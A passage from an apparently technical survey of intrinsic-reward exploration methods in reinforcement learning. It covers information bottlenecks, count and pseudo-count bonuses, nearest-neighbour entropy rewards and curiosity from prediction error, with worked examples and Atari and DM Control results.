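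Their encoder has three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, and outputs a mean and a variance for each feature. One further layer predicts the return from a sample of the representation. Up to scaling, the loss is

L = E[(y − ŷ(z))²] + β E[D_KL(p(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))]

where y is the extrinsic return that followed observation x, ŷ(z) is the prediction, and N(0, I) is the standard Gaussian reference. The divergence for a single observation, without the β, is the intrinsic reward. A standard policy-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, then combines it with the extrinsic reward.

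Curiosity-Bottleneck's reward is not task-independent. Its formula contains no explicit goal, but the encoder's target is the value of an observation for the current task. An observation gets a high reward if it is both rare and relevant to that task, so a different task would produce different rewards in the same environment. Kim and colleagues call what the reward measures "task-specific novelty".

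#### Before the first extrinsic reward

Until the agent finds an extrinsic reward, every return is zero, and the value predictor can be accurate by always predicting zero. Only the KL penalty then shapes the representation. Kim and colleagues argue that the bonus still works in this phase as a general novelty signal. Training pulls the representations of frequent observations towards the reference distribution, so new observations take more bits to encode, whether or not they matter to the task.

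This signal exists only because training is incomplete. With a constant target, the loss is lowest when the network encodes every observation in zero bits. It can do this by ignoring its input, and then it also uses zero bits for observations it has never seen. An agent that goes a long time without extrinsic reward may therefore lose its intrinsic reward as well. Kim and colleagues rescale the intrinsic reward during training, which could keep it from vanishing numerically but would also magnify whatever differences remain.

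*Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested Curiosity-Bottleneck in this condition, with the extrinsic reward set to zero throughout. It compared the method with three others on 18 Atari games, using the game score only for evaluation. The paper's own method, whose encoder predicts the next observation instead of the return, did best in 15 games. Curiosity-Bottleneck was designed to use extrinsic reward, so this test is weak evidence of how well it works as intended. The results do suggest that, without extrinsic reward, its intrinsic reward is a poor substitute for one from an encoder with a task-independent target.

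#### Results with distractions

Kim and colleagues first tested the number of bits as a novelty measure on still images, with the class label as the target. They removed between 10% and 90% of one class's training images from MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. The number of bits for unseen images from that class fell steadily as they kept more of its training images.

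They then added a distraction to some of the images: small boxes of noise, a shrunken picture from another class, or noise on every pixel. A good novelty measure should respond to how rare the class is and ignore how rare the distraction is. Kim and colleagues scored this with a signal-to-distraction ratio, where higher is better. They compared their method with three alternatives. The first is the same network without the KL penalty. The second, random network distillation (RND), uses the error of a network that learns to imitate a fixed random network. The third, SimHash, counts how often similar images have appeared.

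| Method | Digits: boxes | Digits: pixel noise | Digits: object | Clothing: boxes | Clothing: pixel noise | Clothing: object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-Bottleneck | 2.57 | 1.76 | 2.82 | 4.97 | 1.78 | 3.09 |
| Without KL penalty | 1.11 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| RND | 2.29 | 0.57 | 2.18 | 1.44 | 0.53 | 1.70 |
| SimHash | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

Curiosity-Bottleneck has the highest score in every column, though its lead over RND is small for digits with boxes. It has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from class labels that indicate what to ignore, which RND and SimHash lack. Labels alone are not enough, since the network without the penalty also had them and scored below RND in five of the six columns. But that network also uses a different reward, the encoder's standard deviation, so we can't attribute the whole difference to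 the penalty.

The next test was Treasure Hunt, a grid world in which the agent collects items that it can see only from nearby. Noisy boxes appeared on the screen when the agent stood still for a while or, in another version, when it approached a corner. Agents with the other intrinsic rewards often stopped moving or stayed near the corners. The Curiosity-Bottleneck agent collected far more reward on average over five runs. A map of which parts of the image influenced its policy showed that it attended to the boxes early in training and mostly ignored them later, after it had collected enough items. This matches the two-phase account, at least in an environment where an agent can find its first reward by wandering.

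Finally, Kim and colleagues added noisy boxes to a tenth of the frames in three Atari games with sparse rewards, *Gravitar*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Solaris*. Their agent outscored the others when the boxes were present and remained competitive when they were not. They ran each condition only twice, too few times to rank the agents reliably.

### Do unfamiliar observations get long codes?

Both methods rely on an encoder using many bits for unfamiliar observations. In the image test, the thinned-out class was rare, but the encoder had still trained on some examples of it. A stricter test uses images of a kind absent from the encoder's training data.

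Kim and colleagues cite such a test as support. Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018), in *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, trained an information bottleneck to classify Fashion-MNIST and then used the KL divergence to separate ordinary clothing images from unfamiliar ones. A random unfamiliar image had a higher KL divergence than a random familiar one 97.6% of the time for pure noise, 92.7% for handwritten digits and 89.7% for clothing turned upside down, but only 68.7% for clothing flipped left to right, where chance is 50%. Flipping greatly increased the divergence for shoes, because nearly all the shoes in the training set point the same way, but changed it little for most other clothes, which are roughly symmetrical.

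The number of bits thus detected several kinds of unfamiliar image, but in a more favourable setting than that of Variational State Encoding and Curiosity-Bottleneck. Those two rewards use one fixed Gaussian as the reference distribution, whereas this network learned a mixture of 200 Gaussians together with the encoder, so the reference could adapt to where the codes of familiar images lay. A high number of bits also did not always mean an unfamiliar kind of image. In a related model with a two-dimensional code, only five of the ten images that took the most bits were upside down. The other five included a sandal that the model misclassified as a sneaker and two pictures that each showed two pairs of trousers.

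Research on generative models gives more reason for caution. These models assign each image a probability, and a higher probability means a shorter code. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a well-known failure in which models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles give higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which they have never seen. The unfamiliar images tend to get shorter codes when they are simpler than the training images. *Likelihood Regret* (2020) confirms that variational autoencoders can fail this way, including one trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

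Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose an explanation based on the difference between the most probable points and typical ones. In a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, the density is highest at the origin, yet almost every sample lies about 10 units away from it. At a fixed precision, a point at the origin would have a code about 72 bits shorter than a typical sample's, although samples practically never fall there. The paper therefore proposes flagging inputs whose probability is either unusually high or unusually low. An intrinsic reward that increases with code length rewards only the low-probability inputs.

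These failures concern the total code for an image, which in an autoencoder includes both the reconstruction error and the KL term, so they do not directly show that the KL term fails. In fact, Alemi and colleagues' bottleneck separated clothing from digits fairly well, the same pair of datasets on which the autoencoder failed. But the KL term also has two weaknesses.

One problem is posterior collapse, where the encoder outputs the reference distribution for every input, so the reward disappears. Curiosity-Bottleneck is at risk of this before the first extrinsic reward. An autoencoder with a powerful decoder is also at risk, like the one whose code carried only 0.0002 nats.

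The encoder can also map an unfamiliar observation close to the reference. Suppose it represents a familiar goal by a feature with mean 2 and variance 0.25, which takes 3.34 bits. The agent enters a dark room for the first time. If the image activates few of the network's features, the encoder may output a mean near 0 and a variance near 1, so the new room takes almost no bits. The agent would get more reward by returning to the goal. Training cannot rule this out, because the loss includes only observations the agent has already made.

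### Information Content based Exploration

Counting avoids this dependence on how an encoder responds to unfamiliar input. Chmura, Burhani and Shi (2023), in *Information Content based Exploration*, measure the variety of what the agent sees within one episode, meaning one run from start to finish. For each pixel, they count how often each value has occurred so far and compute the entropy of those frequencies. The sum over all pixels is H_t, and the reward is the increase at each step:

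r_int = H_t − H_{t−1}

They illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, each of which changes from 0 to 1 when the agent visits it. The agent starts in the first cell, bumps into the wall and then moves right twice, so it observes 1000, 1000, 1100 and 1110. The values of H_t are 0, 0, 0.92 and 1.81 bits, so the reward for the last step is 0.89 bits. If the agent then stood still, the rewards for the next two steps would be 0.13 and −0.02 bits. Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to its final entropy.

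In a 40 × 40 grid of such cells, the agent visited up to 300 different cells in 400 steps, far more than without the bonus. This environment suits the method because the image shows where the agent has been. In another version, one route to the goal ran through cells that did not change when the agent visited them. The reward covers only variety visible in the observation, so the agent with the bonus kept to the cells that changed and failed to reach the goal, while an agent without it found the goal by random search.

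Chmura and colleagues argue that rewarding the increase in entropy, instead of the entropy itself, cancels persistent white noise. This is true only once the measured entropy has levelled off. With 255 grey levels, a pixel that shows fresh noise for 400 steps contributes about 7.5 bits, whereas a grid cell that changes once contributes at most 1 bit. Noise that appears everywhere would have little effect on the agent's choices, but a television that the agent can choose to watch would still attract it. The counts also reset each episode, so the agent can earn the same reward every time by repeating the same varied route.

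On Atari, the bonus slightly reduced performance in *Pong* and *Breakout*, which have frequent rewards. It helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, in a version of *Pong* that delivers the whole score at the end, and in *Super Mario*, where the agent trained without extrinsic reward. Chmura and colleagues report better results than RND and a curiosity method. However, their formula for the curiosity method rewards the error of its inverse model, while the original rewards the error of its forward model, so this comparison may not represent the original fairly.

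#### A compressed version

An extension of the method counts features of a compressed representation instead of pixels. An autoencoder maps each image to 128 numbers. The algorithm multiplies these by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives a code of 16 binary digits. Similar images tend to get the same code. The agent's reward is the increase in the summed entropy of the 16 digits. The agent can receive at most 16 bits per episode, compared with nearly 12,800 bits for a 40 × 40 image with 255 grey levels.

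In *Pong* and *Starpilot*, the agent learned faster with the compressed codes than with pixels, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it reached a higher score. Chmura and colleagues call these results initial. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the image, so its training does not teach it to leave out a large random picture, although the short code will lose some of the picture's detail.

Adding up the entropies of the separate digits is also riskier with a code this short. If an agent alternated between two observations with opposite codes, each digit would be 0 and 1 equally often, and the sum would be the full 16 bits, although the true entropy is 1 bit. Chmura and colleagues point out that such an overestimate cancels if it stays constant over time, but an agent that learns to exploit it would make it grow.

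### Compression progress

Schmidhuber rewards a reduction in code length instead of the length itself. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that a compressor p needs for the agent's history h. After the compressor has learned, changing from p_old to p_new, the reward is

r_int = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

Suppose a compressor at first needs 8 bits to encode a patterned image and 8 bits to encode a screen of static. Once it learns the pattern, it needs only 3 bits for the patterned image but still needs 8 for the static. An agent rewarded for the reduction in code length receives 5 bits of reward for the patterned image and none for the static. If the reward were the code length itself, the agent would receive 8 bits for each image at first, then 3 for the patterned image and 8 for the static, so it would come to prefer static.

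Both compressors have to encode the same history. Otherwise, if the agent turned from the static to a dark wall that takes 0 bits to encode, the comparison would show 8 bits of progress even though the compressor had learned nothing. With a history of a million observations, computing a single reward therefore takes two million evaluations. Schmidhuber lists measuring progress accurately without such frequent evaluations as an open problem.

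The reward can also arrive long after the action that earned it. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the compressor trains separately while the agent continues to act, and the reward arrives when an evaluation finishes. The agent has to work out which of its past actions supplied the useful data and anticipate that the reward for any pattern will shrink as the compressor learns it. Schmidhuber notes that traditional reinforcement-learning algorithms are not guaranteed to behave optimally in that situation.

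Compression progress depends on the learner as well as the data. A compressor that only tracks statistics needs about 3.3 bits for each digit of π, however long it trains, even though a short program can generate all the digits. An agent rewarded for this compressor's progress would get no more reward from π than from static. If the compressor is a neural network, training on new observations can also make it worse at encoding old ones, so a measured loss of progress may reflect forgetting.

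An agent can avoid re-encoding its history by tracking its beliefs about the environment. *VIME* (2016), which rewards information gain, proves that information gain is closely related to improvement in compression. If the agent updates its beliefs perfectly, the improvement in compression equals the KL divergence of its old beliefs from its new ones. Information gain is the divergence in the opposite direction, and the experiments found no significant difference between the two. A neural network's updates are approximate, so the equality is not exact in practice.

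Another approach is to measure progress only on the latest step. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) compares this kind of learning progress with surprisal, the code length of the next state given the current state and action. Both led to efficient exploration on several difficult benchmarks, but surprisal was more robust across tasks and much easier to compute, because it needs only one model and one evaluation. However, surprisal has the noisy-TV problem because it is a code length.

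## How do distances and counts among compressed states measure novelty?

Unlike a reward based on code length, which never runs out, a reward based on counting fades. If the agent has been in a state N times, the usual count bonus is

r_int = β / √N

A bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, gives β on the first visit, β/2 on the fourth and β/10 on the hundredth. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare et al., 2016) attributes the square root to the agent's statistical uncertainty about what happens in a state, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In environments small enough to list every state, an algorithm with this kind of bonus has a guaranteed limit on how far it falls short of the best policy.

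Counts of raw observations still have a form of the noisy-TV problem. After 800 steps in a room without a television, the bonus is about 0.035β. In the room with the eight-picture television, each picture has a count of about 100 after 800 steps, so the bonus is about 0.1β. A screen of static would almost never repeat a picture, so nearly every frame would count as a first visit and earn the full β.

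Camera images cause similar trouble even without a television. They rarely repeat exactly, so their counts are nearly always zero, and the bonus is the same everywhere and doesn't guide the agent. For counts to be useful, similar observations have to be counted together.

### Counting codes instead of images

In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) convert each image to a short binary code and count how often each code appears. Their simplest version, SimHash, uses the same random-matrix coding as the compressed version of Chmura and colleagues' method, but applies it directly to the pixels. Longer codes distinguish images more finely. Because images with similar pixels can show different situations, they also train an autoencoder to supply the code.

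One layer of the autoencoder has outputs between 0 and 1, which the algorithm rounds to binary digits. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.7 both round to 1, but the decoder can still distinguish them, so two very different images could share a code and still be reconstructed perfectly. Adding random noise to the outputs during training forces the network to move them further apart. A second term in the loss pushes each output towards 0 or 1, because an unused output could otherwise stay near 1/2 and its digit would keep changing as training continued. SimHash then shortens the resulting code.

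Flipped digits matter because each count is stored under a state's code. If training changes the code for a familiar room, the room's count restarts at zero and the room looks new. Tang and colleagues reduce this risk by using very short codes or training the autoencoder more slowly.

They tested the bonus, added to the game score, on six Atari games. The table gives average scores after 50 million steps:

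| Game | No bonus | Pixel codes | Autoencoder codes | Hand-designed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 16.5 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 28.4 |
| *Frostbite* | 2869 | 4683 | 5214 | 3150 |
| *Gravitar* | 486 | 468 | 482 | 604 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 0 | 75 | 238 |
| *Solaris* | 2758 | 2897 | 4467 | 1201 |
| *Venture* | 121 | 263 | 445 | 616 |

The autoencoder codes scored higher than the pixel codes in every game, though only barely in *Gravitar*. The hand-designed features beat the autoencoder in three games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. An autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct the screen, which may not be what distinguishes one stage of a game from another.

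A follow-up, *Hashing over Predicted Future Frames for Informed Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), applies the same kind of count to frames that a model predicts. The agent can then estimate how novel the result of an action will be before taking it.

### Pseudo-counts

Bellemare and colleagues infer a count from a density model, which assigns a probability to each observation. Let ρ be the probability of an observation x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after the model trains on it once. If the model were keeping exact counts, with N̂ occurrences of x among n̂ observations, these would be

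ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives the pseudo-count

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose training on x raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.28. The pseudo-count is 6, as if x had occurred 6 times in 24 observations. If the probability rose to 0.5 instead, the pseudo-count would be only 0.5. The more the model learns from training on x once, the less familiar x must have been. Because the model generalises between similar images, an image the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count.

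The prediction gain, log ρ′ − log ρ, connects counting to compression progress. It is the reduction in the code length of x when the model trains on it. Bellemare and colleagues prove that information gain is at most the prediction gain, which is at most both 1/N̂ and 1/√N̂. In the example, the prediction gain is 0.11 nats, 1/N̂ is 0.17 and 1/√N̂ is 0.41. An earlier theoretical result shows that bonuses no larger than a multiple of 1/N fade too quickly to guarantee near-optimal behaviour, so Bellemare and colleagues base their bonus on 1/√N̂.

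In principle, a pseudo-count can also handle static. Once a density model has learned the statistics of static, it hardly changes after training on another frame, so ρ′ is close to ρ and the pseudo-count is high. But while the model is still learning those statistics, each frame changes it, and with thousands of pixels this phase could be long.

The first density model was simple and worked directly on pixels. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in proportion to the true count. It was only a fraction of the true count, but it was still higher for common events than for rare ones. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that received the bonus in addition to the game score learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

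*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaces the simple model with PixelCNN, a neural network, and examines whether a better density model improves exploration. It notes that the learning rate of any such model has to fall over time, because otherwise a familiar image would keep changing the model and never acquire a high pseudo-count.

The density model can also work on features instead of pixels. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the pseudo-count formula to the probability of an observation's features, so two observations with the same features share a count. φ-EB uses this method with features that come from learning to estimate the agent's return, so a room counts as new only if it differs in a feature that has mattered for predicting return. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) emphasises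 that earlier pseudo-counts instead use a density over states.

### From nearest neighbours to entropy

A compressed representation usually consists of real numbers, and two representations rarely match exactly. Measuring the distance between them avoids dividing them into codes. An observation is probably new if its representation is far from those of past observations.

The distance to nearby representations also provides an estimate of entropy. Take n stored representations with m features each. Around representation z_i, draw the smallest ball that contains its k nearest neighbours, and let R_i be its radius. The volume of the ball is c R_i^m, where c depends only on m. It holds k of the n points, so the probability density near z_i is about k / (n c R_i^m). Entropy is the average of the negative logarithm of the density, which gives

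H ≈ (1/n) Σ log(n c R_i^m / k) = (m/n) Σ log R_i + constant

The full estimator adds a correction that depends only on k. An agent can therefore raise the entropy of its experience by visiting places whose representations have distant neighbours. A common form of the reward is

r_int = log(1 + mean distance to the k nearest stored representations)

Averaging over k neighbours makes the reward steadier, and the 1 keeps it finite when the distance is zero.

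Suppose k = 1 and the stored representations are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). A new observation at (3,0) is 2 away from its nearest neighbour, so it earns log(1 + 2) = 1.10, as does one at (0,3). Now suppose further training shrinks the first feature tenfold. The first observation moves to (0.3,0) and its nearest neighbour to (0.1,0), so the distance falls to 0.2 and the reward to log(1 + 0.2) = 0.18. The observation at (0,3) still earns 1.10. The agent now has much more reason to explore along the second feature than along the first, even though the environment has not changed, because the encoder's training determines which differences count as novelty.

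This reward avoids a weakness of bit-based rewards, which can stay high for a familiar goal with a precise code and be low for a dark room the agent has never seen. If the agent visits a goal often, the stored states soon include close neighbours of it, so the reward for reaching it falls. The agent is rewarded for entering the dark room unless the encoder places the room near something familiar.

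The reward can fade more slowly when there are more features. If random variation fills all m dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbours takes about 2^m times as many observations, which is 4 times as many for two features and 32,768 times as many for 15. A television that varies many features would therefore look novel for a very long time. According to *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), maximising this kind of entropy can also lead to a policy that visits some states with a vanishing probability. The paper suggests using Rényi entropy instead.

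### APT, Proto-RL and RE3

Three methods from 2021 use nearest-neighbour rewards with different encoders.

*Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021) introduces Active Pre-Training (APT). APT's encoder produces 15 features and learns by contrastive training on two randomly shifted and recoloured copies of each image. APT finds neighbours within a random batch of past observations. The published reward raises each distance to the power m before averaging, so (3,0) in the two-feature example gets a reward of log 5 = 1.61 instead of 1.10.

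A random batch may contain nothing from an area the agent has just discovered, in which case the distances will be too large. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) proposes Proto-RL, which addresses this with 512 learned vectors called prototypes. The encoder learns to predict from one observation which prototypes the next observation will match. The training targets spread each batch evenly over the prototypes, which helps prevent representation collapse. The algorithm then draws candidate neighbours evenly from the prototypes, so rare areas are better represented.

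RE3, introduced in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (Seo, Chen and colleagues, 2021), encodes images with a convolutional network whose random weights are never trained. Because the weights stay fixed, RE3 can store each representation once and compare new observations with the whole history.

| Method | Encoder | Reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
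| APT | Contrastive | log(1 + mean of distances to the power m) | Median of 47.5% of human level on 26 Atari games, against 26.8% for DrQ without pre-training |
| Proto-RL | Prototype prediction | Distance to the k-th neighbour | Beat DrQ on 6 of 8 DM Control tasks with half as many steps of extrinsic reward |
| RE3 | Random, untrained | log(1 + distance to the k-th neighbour) | Return of 601.6 on a sparse-reward version of Cheetah Run, where DrQ and the same algorithm without RE3 both failed |

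The APT agent first explored each Atari game for 250 million steps without extrinsic reward, then trained for 100,000 steps with it. DrQ had only the 100,000 steps, so the gain required far more experience. In a shorter test on *Ms. Pac-Man*, APT reached nearly 27 times as many distinct memory states of the game as an agent rewarded only for staying alive. This is more direct evidence that APT's intrinsic reward causes exploration.

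Proto-RL trained for 500,000 steps without extrinsic reward and then 500,000 with it, while DrQ trained for a million with it. Proto-RL also did better than APT on all eight tasks. But it kept adding its intrinsic reward during the second phase, and it did worse without it, particularly when extrinsic rewards were sparse. Its results therefore reflect both the pre-trained encoder and continued exploration.

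### Does training the encoder help?

The RE3 experiments test how much learned compression adds. A random network also reduces an image to fewer numbers, but it isn't trained to retain any particular information. Seo and colleagues compared it on DM Control with encoders trained by contrastive learning, as part of an inverse model, or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The agent with the random encoder learned fastest.

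The researchers attribute the random encoder's advantage to its stability. While an encoder trains, the distance between two fixed observations keeps changing, and so does the reward. To check that the random encoder led to wider exploration, they let agents control a hopping body without extrinsic reward and estimated the entropy of its true physical states. The entropy was higher with the random encoder than with the contrastive encoder or the inverse model, but they tested only one body, with three runs.

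Liu and Abbeel found the opposite on Atari, where replacing APT's contrastive encoder with a fixed random one reduced the median score from 47.5% to 33.2% of human level, which was still above DrQ. Seo and colleagues, however, found that random encoders beat contrastive ones on average over six Atari games. The two tests used different learning algorithms, and in one the agents explored for a long time before receiving any extrinsic reward. Learned compression is not necessary for a useful distance, at least when the images come from simple simulations. It is still unclear whether learned compression helps in more complex ones.

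None of these comparisons includes a television showing random pictures. A learned encoder should have its greatest advantage there, because a random encoder is not trained to discard such pictures. Seo and colleagues made the method more robust to simple Gaussian noise by averaging several random encoders. They expect that pretrained fixed encoders may work better in visually complex environments, and they do not claim that exploration can do without representation learning.

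A novelty reward depends on separating familiar states from unfamiliar ones, and the type of training affects how well an autoencoder does this. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025) reverses the usual novelty reward by rewarding an agent for observations that an autoencoder trained on an expert's behaviour reconstructs well. It uses ordinary autoencoders because variational ones generalised too much and separated the expert's states from others poorly. The reward is not task-independent, because the expert was performing a task.

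### Novelty as mutual information

In their 2022 survey, Aubret and colleagues bring these methods under one objective. They define novelty seeking as maximising the mutual information between the state S and its representation Z:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S | Z)

An agent can increase this quantity by visiting more varied states, which raises H(S), or by training its encoder to distinguish states better, which lowers H(S | Z). Most methods do both, the first through the reward and the second through representation learning, but RE3 does only the first.

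The agent in the earlier example divides its time among five rooms in shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, so H(S) is 1.875 bits. If the encoder gives the two rarest rooms the same representation, H(S | Z) is 0.125 bits and I(S;Z) is 1.75 bits. Visiting all the rooms equally often raises I(S;Z) to 1.92 bits. Training the encoder to separate the last two rooms then raises it to the maximum, 2.32 bits.

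This is Linsker's infomax principle with actions added, and it has the same problem with noise, because an agent can raise I(S;Z) by watching a television and storing the picture.

### Novelty search with an information bottleneck

Tao, François-Lavet and Pineau (2020), in *Novelty Search in Representational Space for Sample Efficient Exploration*, use what is predictable as the target. Let X′ be the next observation, Z′ its representation, Z the current representation and A the action. They aim to minimise

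I(Z′;X′) − β I(Z′;{Z,A})

This is Tishby and colleagues' form of the information bottleneck, where β multiplies the relevance term. In the room-and-television example, this form again favours keeping only the room when β is above 1.

Several parts of the training method together approximate this objective. To limit I(Z′;X′), Tao and colleagues choose the smallest number of features they believe can describe the environment, rather than adding a loss term that penalises it. They use two features for a position in a maze, three for a maze with a key and four for a swinging arm. This is the weaker, small-layer form of compression, and it relies on knowing the environment in advance.

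The relevance term equals H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z,A), and each half has its own loss. A forward model g predicts the change in the representation, with the loss

‖z + g(z,a) − z′‖²

which makes the next representation more predictable. The other loss is the average over random pairs of observations of

exp(−C ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

where C is a positive constant. It falls as representations move apart, so it spreads them out and prevents collapse. A further loss penalises successive representations that are more than 0.5 apart, which gives distances a consistent scale. The encoder also learns to predict extrinsic rewards and the end of an episode, so the design is not fully task-independent, although the experiments ignore extrinsic rewards when they test exploration.

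Tao and colleagues define the intrinsic reward as the mean distance to the five nearest representations in the agent's history, without a logarithm. Before each new round of actions, the algorithm trains until the forward model's predictions are accurate enough or training reaches a set limit. It then recomputes the rewards of all past observations with the updated encoder, so that old and new distances are comparable. To choose an action, the agent plans up to five steps ahead with the forward model. Tao and colleagues prove that the reward tends to zero in a finite environment as the agent keeps visiting every state.

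In an open maze with 361 positions, the agent visited 80% of them in about 500 steps and all of them in about 800. It explored both this maze and one with four rooms faster than a random agent and an agent with a count bonus. In the four-room maze, the forward model sometimes treated the gaps between rooms as walls, and the agent relied partly on random actions to get through.

The harder tests were Acrobot, a two-part arm with a motor at only one joint that has to swing above a line, and a maze where a key opens the way to the goal. The table gives the average number of steps to reach the goal over five runs, with standard errors:

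| Method | Acrobot | Maze with key |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the learned representation | 576 ± 66 | 525 ± 73 |
| Bootstrapped DQN (several value estimates) | 593 ± 44 | 1669 ± 291 |
| Forward-model error | 933 ± 142 | 1018 ± 79 |
| RND | 954 ± 86 | 938 ± 136 |
| Hash counts | 1007 ± 175 | 659 ± 72 |
| Random actions | 1713 ± 316 | 1863 ± 308 |

Tao and colleagues' agent has the lowest average in both columns, but its lead over the runner-up is not statistically significant in either (p = 0.85 in Acrobot and p = 0.23 in the maze). Its lead over every other method is significant when they combine the two environments. In Acrobot, time constraints limited RND and the forward-model error to 3,000 training iterations at a time, compared with 50,000 for the other methods.

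The experiments do not isolate the contribution of the bottleneck. Tao and colleagues tested versions without planning, without value estimates and without the loss on successive distances, but none with a different kind of encoder, such as an autoencoder or a random network. All the environments were also deterministic, so none contained anything like a television with an unpredictable picture. Two of the losses would conflict over such a picture, because the forward model's loss would favour discarding it and the spreading loss would favour using it to push representations apart. Which loss would prevail is an open question, and Tao and colleagues leave random environments to future work.

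## When are prediction error and learning progress among compressed states useful rewards?

A distance to stored representations measures how much an observation differs from past ones. With a forward model, an agent can instead measure how much an observation differs from what the model predicted. The generic reward is the squared distance

r_int = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

where z_{t+1} is the encoder's output for the next observation and ẑ_{t+1} is the forward model's prediction of it from z_t and a_t. The reward costs little to compute, because the forward model needs this error for its own training anyway. A familiar place can earn a high reward if something unpredictable happens there, and a new place earns nothing if the model already predicts it correctly.

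### What squared error assumes

In their 2022 survey, Aubret and colleagues derive this reward from the information that the next state s′ gives about the true rules of the environment:

E[log p(s′ | s, a, true rules) − log p(s′ | s, a, h)]

Here h is the agent's history, so the second probability reflects what the agent has learned so far. The difference is large where the environment is more predictable than it is under the agent's model. The difference is zero in front of the eight-picture television once the agent has learned that the pictures are equally likely, because both log-probabilities are then −3 bits.

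The agent cannot compute the first term, because it does not know the true rules. Prediction-error methods leave this term out. In a deterministic environment the omission is harmless, since the true rules give the actual next state a probability of 1, whose logarithm is zero. What remains is surprisal, the code length of the next state under the agent's own model. If that model is a Gaussian centred on the prediction, with a variance of 1 in each of m features, the surprisal in nats is

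−log p(z′ | z, a) = ½‖ẑ′ − z′‖² + (m/2) log 2π

The last term is the same everywhere, so rewarding squared error is equivalent to rewarding surprisal.

In a random environment, the missing term would have cancelled the television's 3 bits. The fixed variance makes this worse, because the model cannot learn that some features are noisier than others. If the noise in one feature has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, its average squared error is 4 instead of 1, however long the model trains. This makes a difference of 1.5 nats in the formula. With a learned variance, the difference would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

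Like rewards based on distances to stored representations, this reward depends on how the encoder scales its features, and representation collapse would reduce it to zero. Aubret and colleagues therefore regard learning suitable features as the main challenge for these methods.

### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) introduced the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which shapes the features with an inverse model that infers the action from z_t and z_{t+1}. If L_inv is the inverse model's loss, training minimises

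(1 − w) L_inv + (w/2) ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖²

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The reward is (η/2)‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖², where η sets its scale. The forward model learns to reduce this error while the policy looks for transitions where it is still large. The inverse model also discourages representation collapse.

In the room-and-television example, a change of room shows which way the agent moved, so the inverse model needs information about the room. The television picture changes at random whatever the agent does, so it does not help identify the action. If the encoder drops the picture, the television stops producing prediction errors. However, the loss does not penalise the encoder for keeping the picture, which is true of any inverse model.

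This protection fails when the agent has a remote control. Suppose the picture stays the same until the agent presses a button, which brings up a random new one. The inverse model can then recognise a button press by comparing the pictures, so training encourages the encoder to keep information about them. The forward model still cannot predict the next picture, so the agent earns a reward for every press. Aubret and colleagues confirm that the ICM remains sensitive to randomness that an action produces. They also note that it can miss an action's delayed effects, a general limitation of inverse models.

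The ICM enabled agents to explore the video games *VizDoom* and *Super Mario Bros*. Its use has since spread beyond games, and *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* (2023) bases a new curiosity reward on it.

### Comparing features

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) compared features for this kind of reward by training agents in 54 standard environments with forward-model error as their only reward. It looked for features that are compact, sufficient (they retain all the information that matters) and stable (they do not change during training, so they do not shift the reward).

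None of the four feature types fully meets all three criteria. The table also includes average scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which Aubret and colleagues collected from the study:

| Features | Sufficient? | Stable? | Approximate score | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | Yes | 160 | 200 million |
| Random network | Not always | Yes | 250 | 100 million |
| Variational autoencoder | Largely | No | 450 | 100 million |
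| Inverse model | Not always | No | 160 | 100 million |

Pixels are sufficient and stable but far from compact. Aubret and colleagues report that predicting them is inefficient in large state spaces, where the Euclidean distance between two images means little. The autoencoder scored highest on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but this is only one game and all four scores are low. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Complex 3D Environments* (2021) notes that random features were surprisingly effective across the Atari games, but Aubret and colleagues report that random features generalised poorly when the environment changed.

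Training the encoder in advance is one way to make learned features stable. The large-scale study suggested this for autoencoders and inverse models, and the 2021 paper tries it with a β-VAE that stays fixed while the agent explores.

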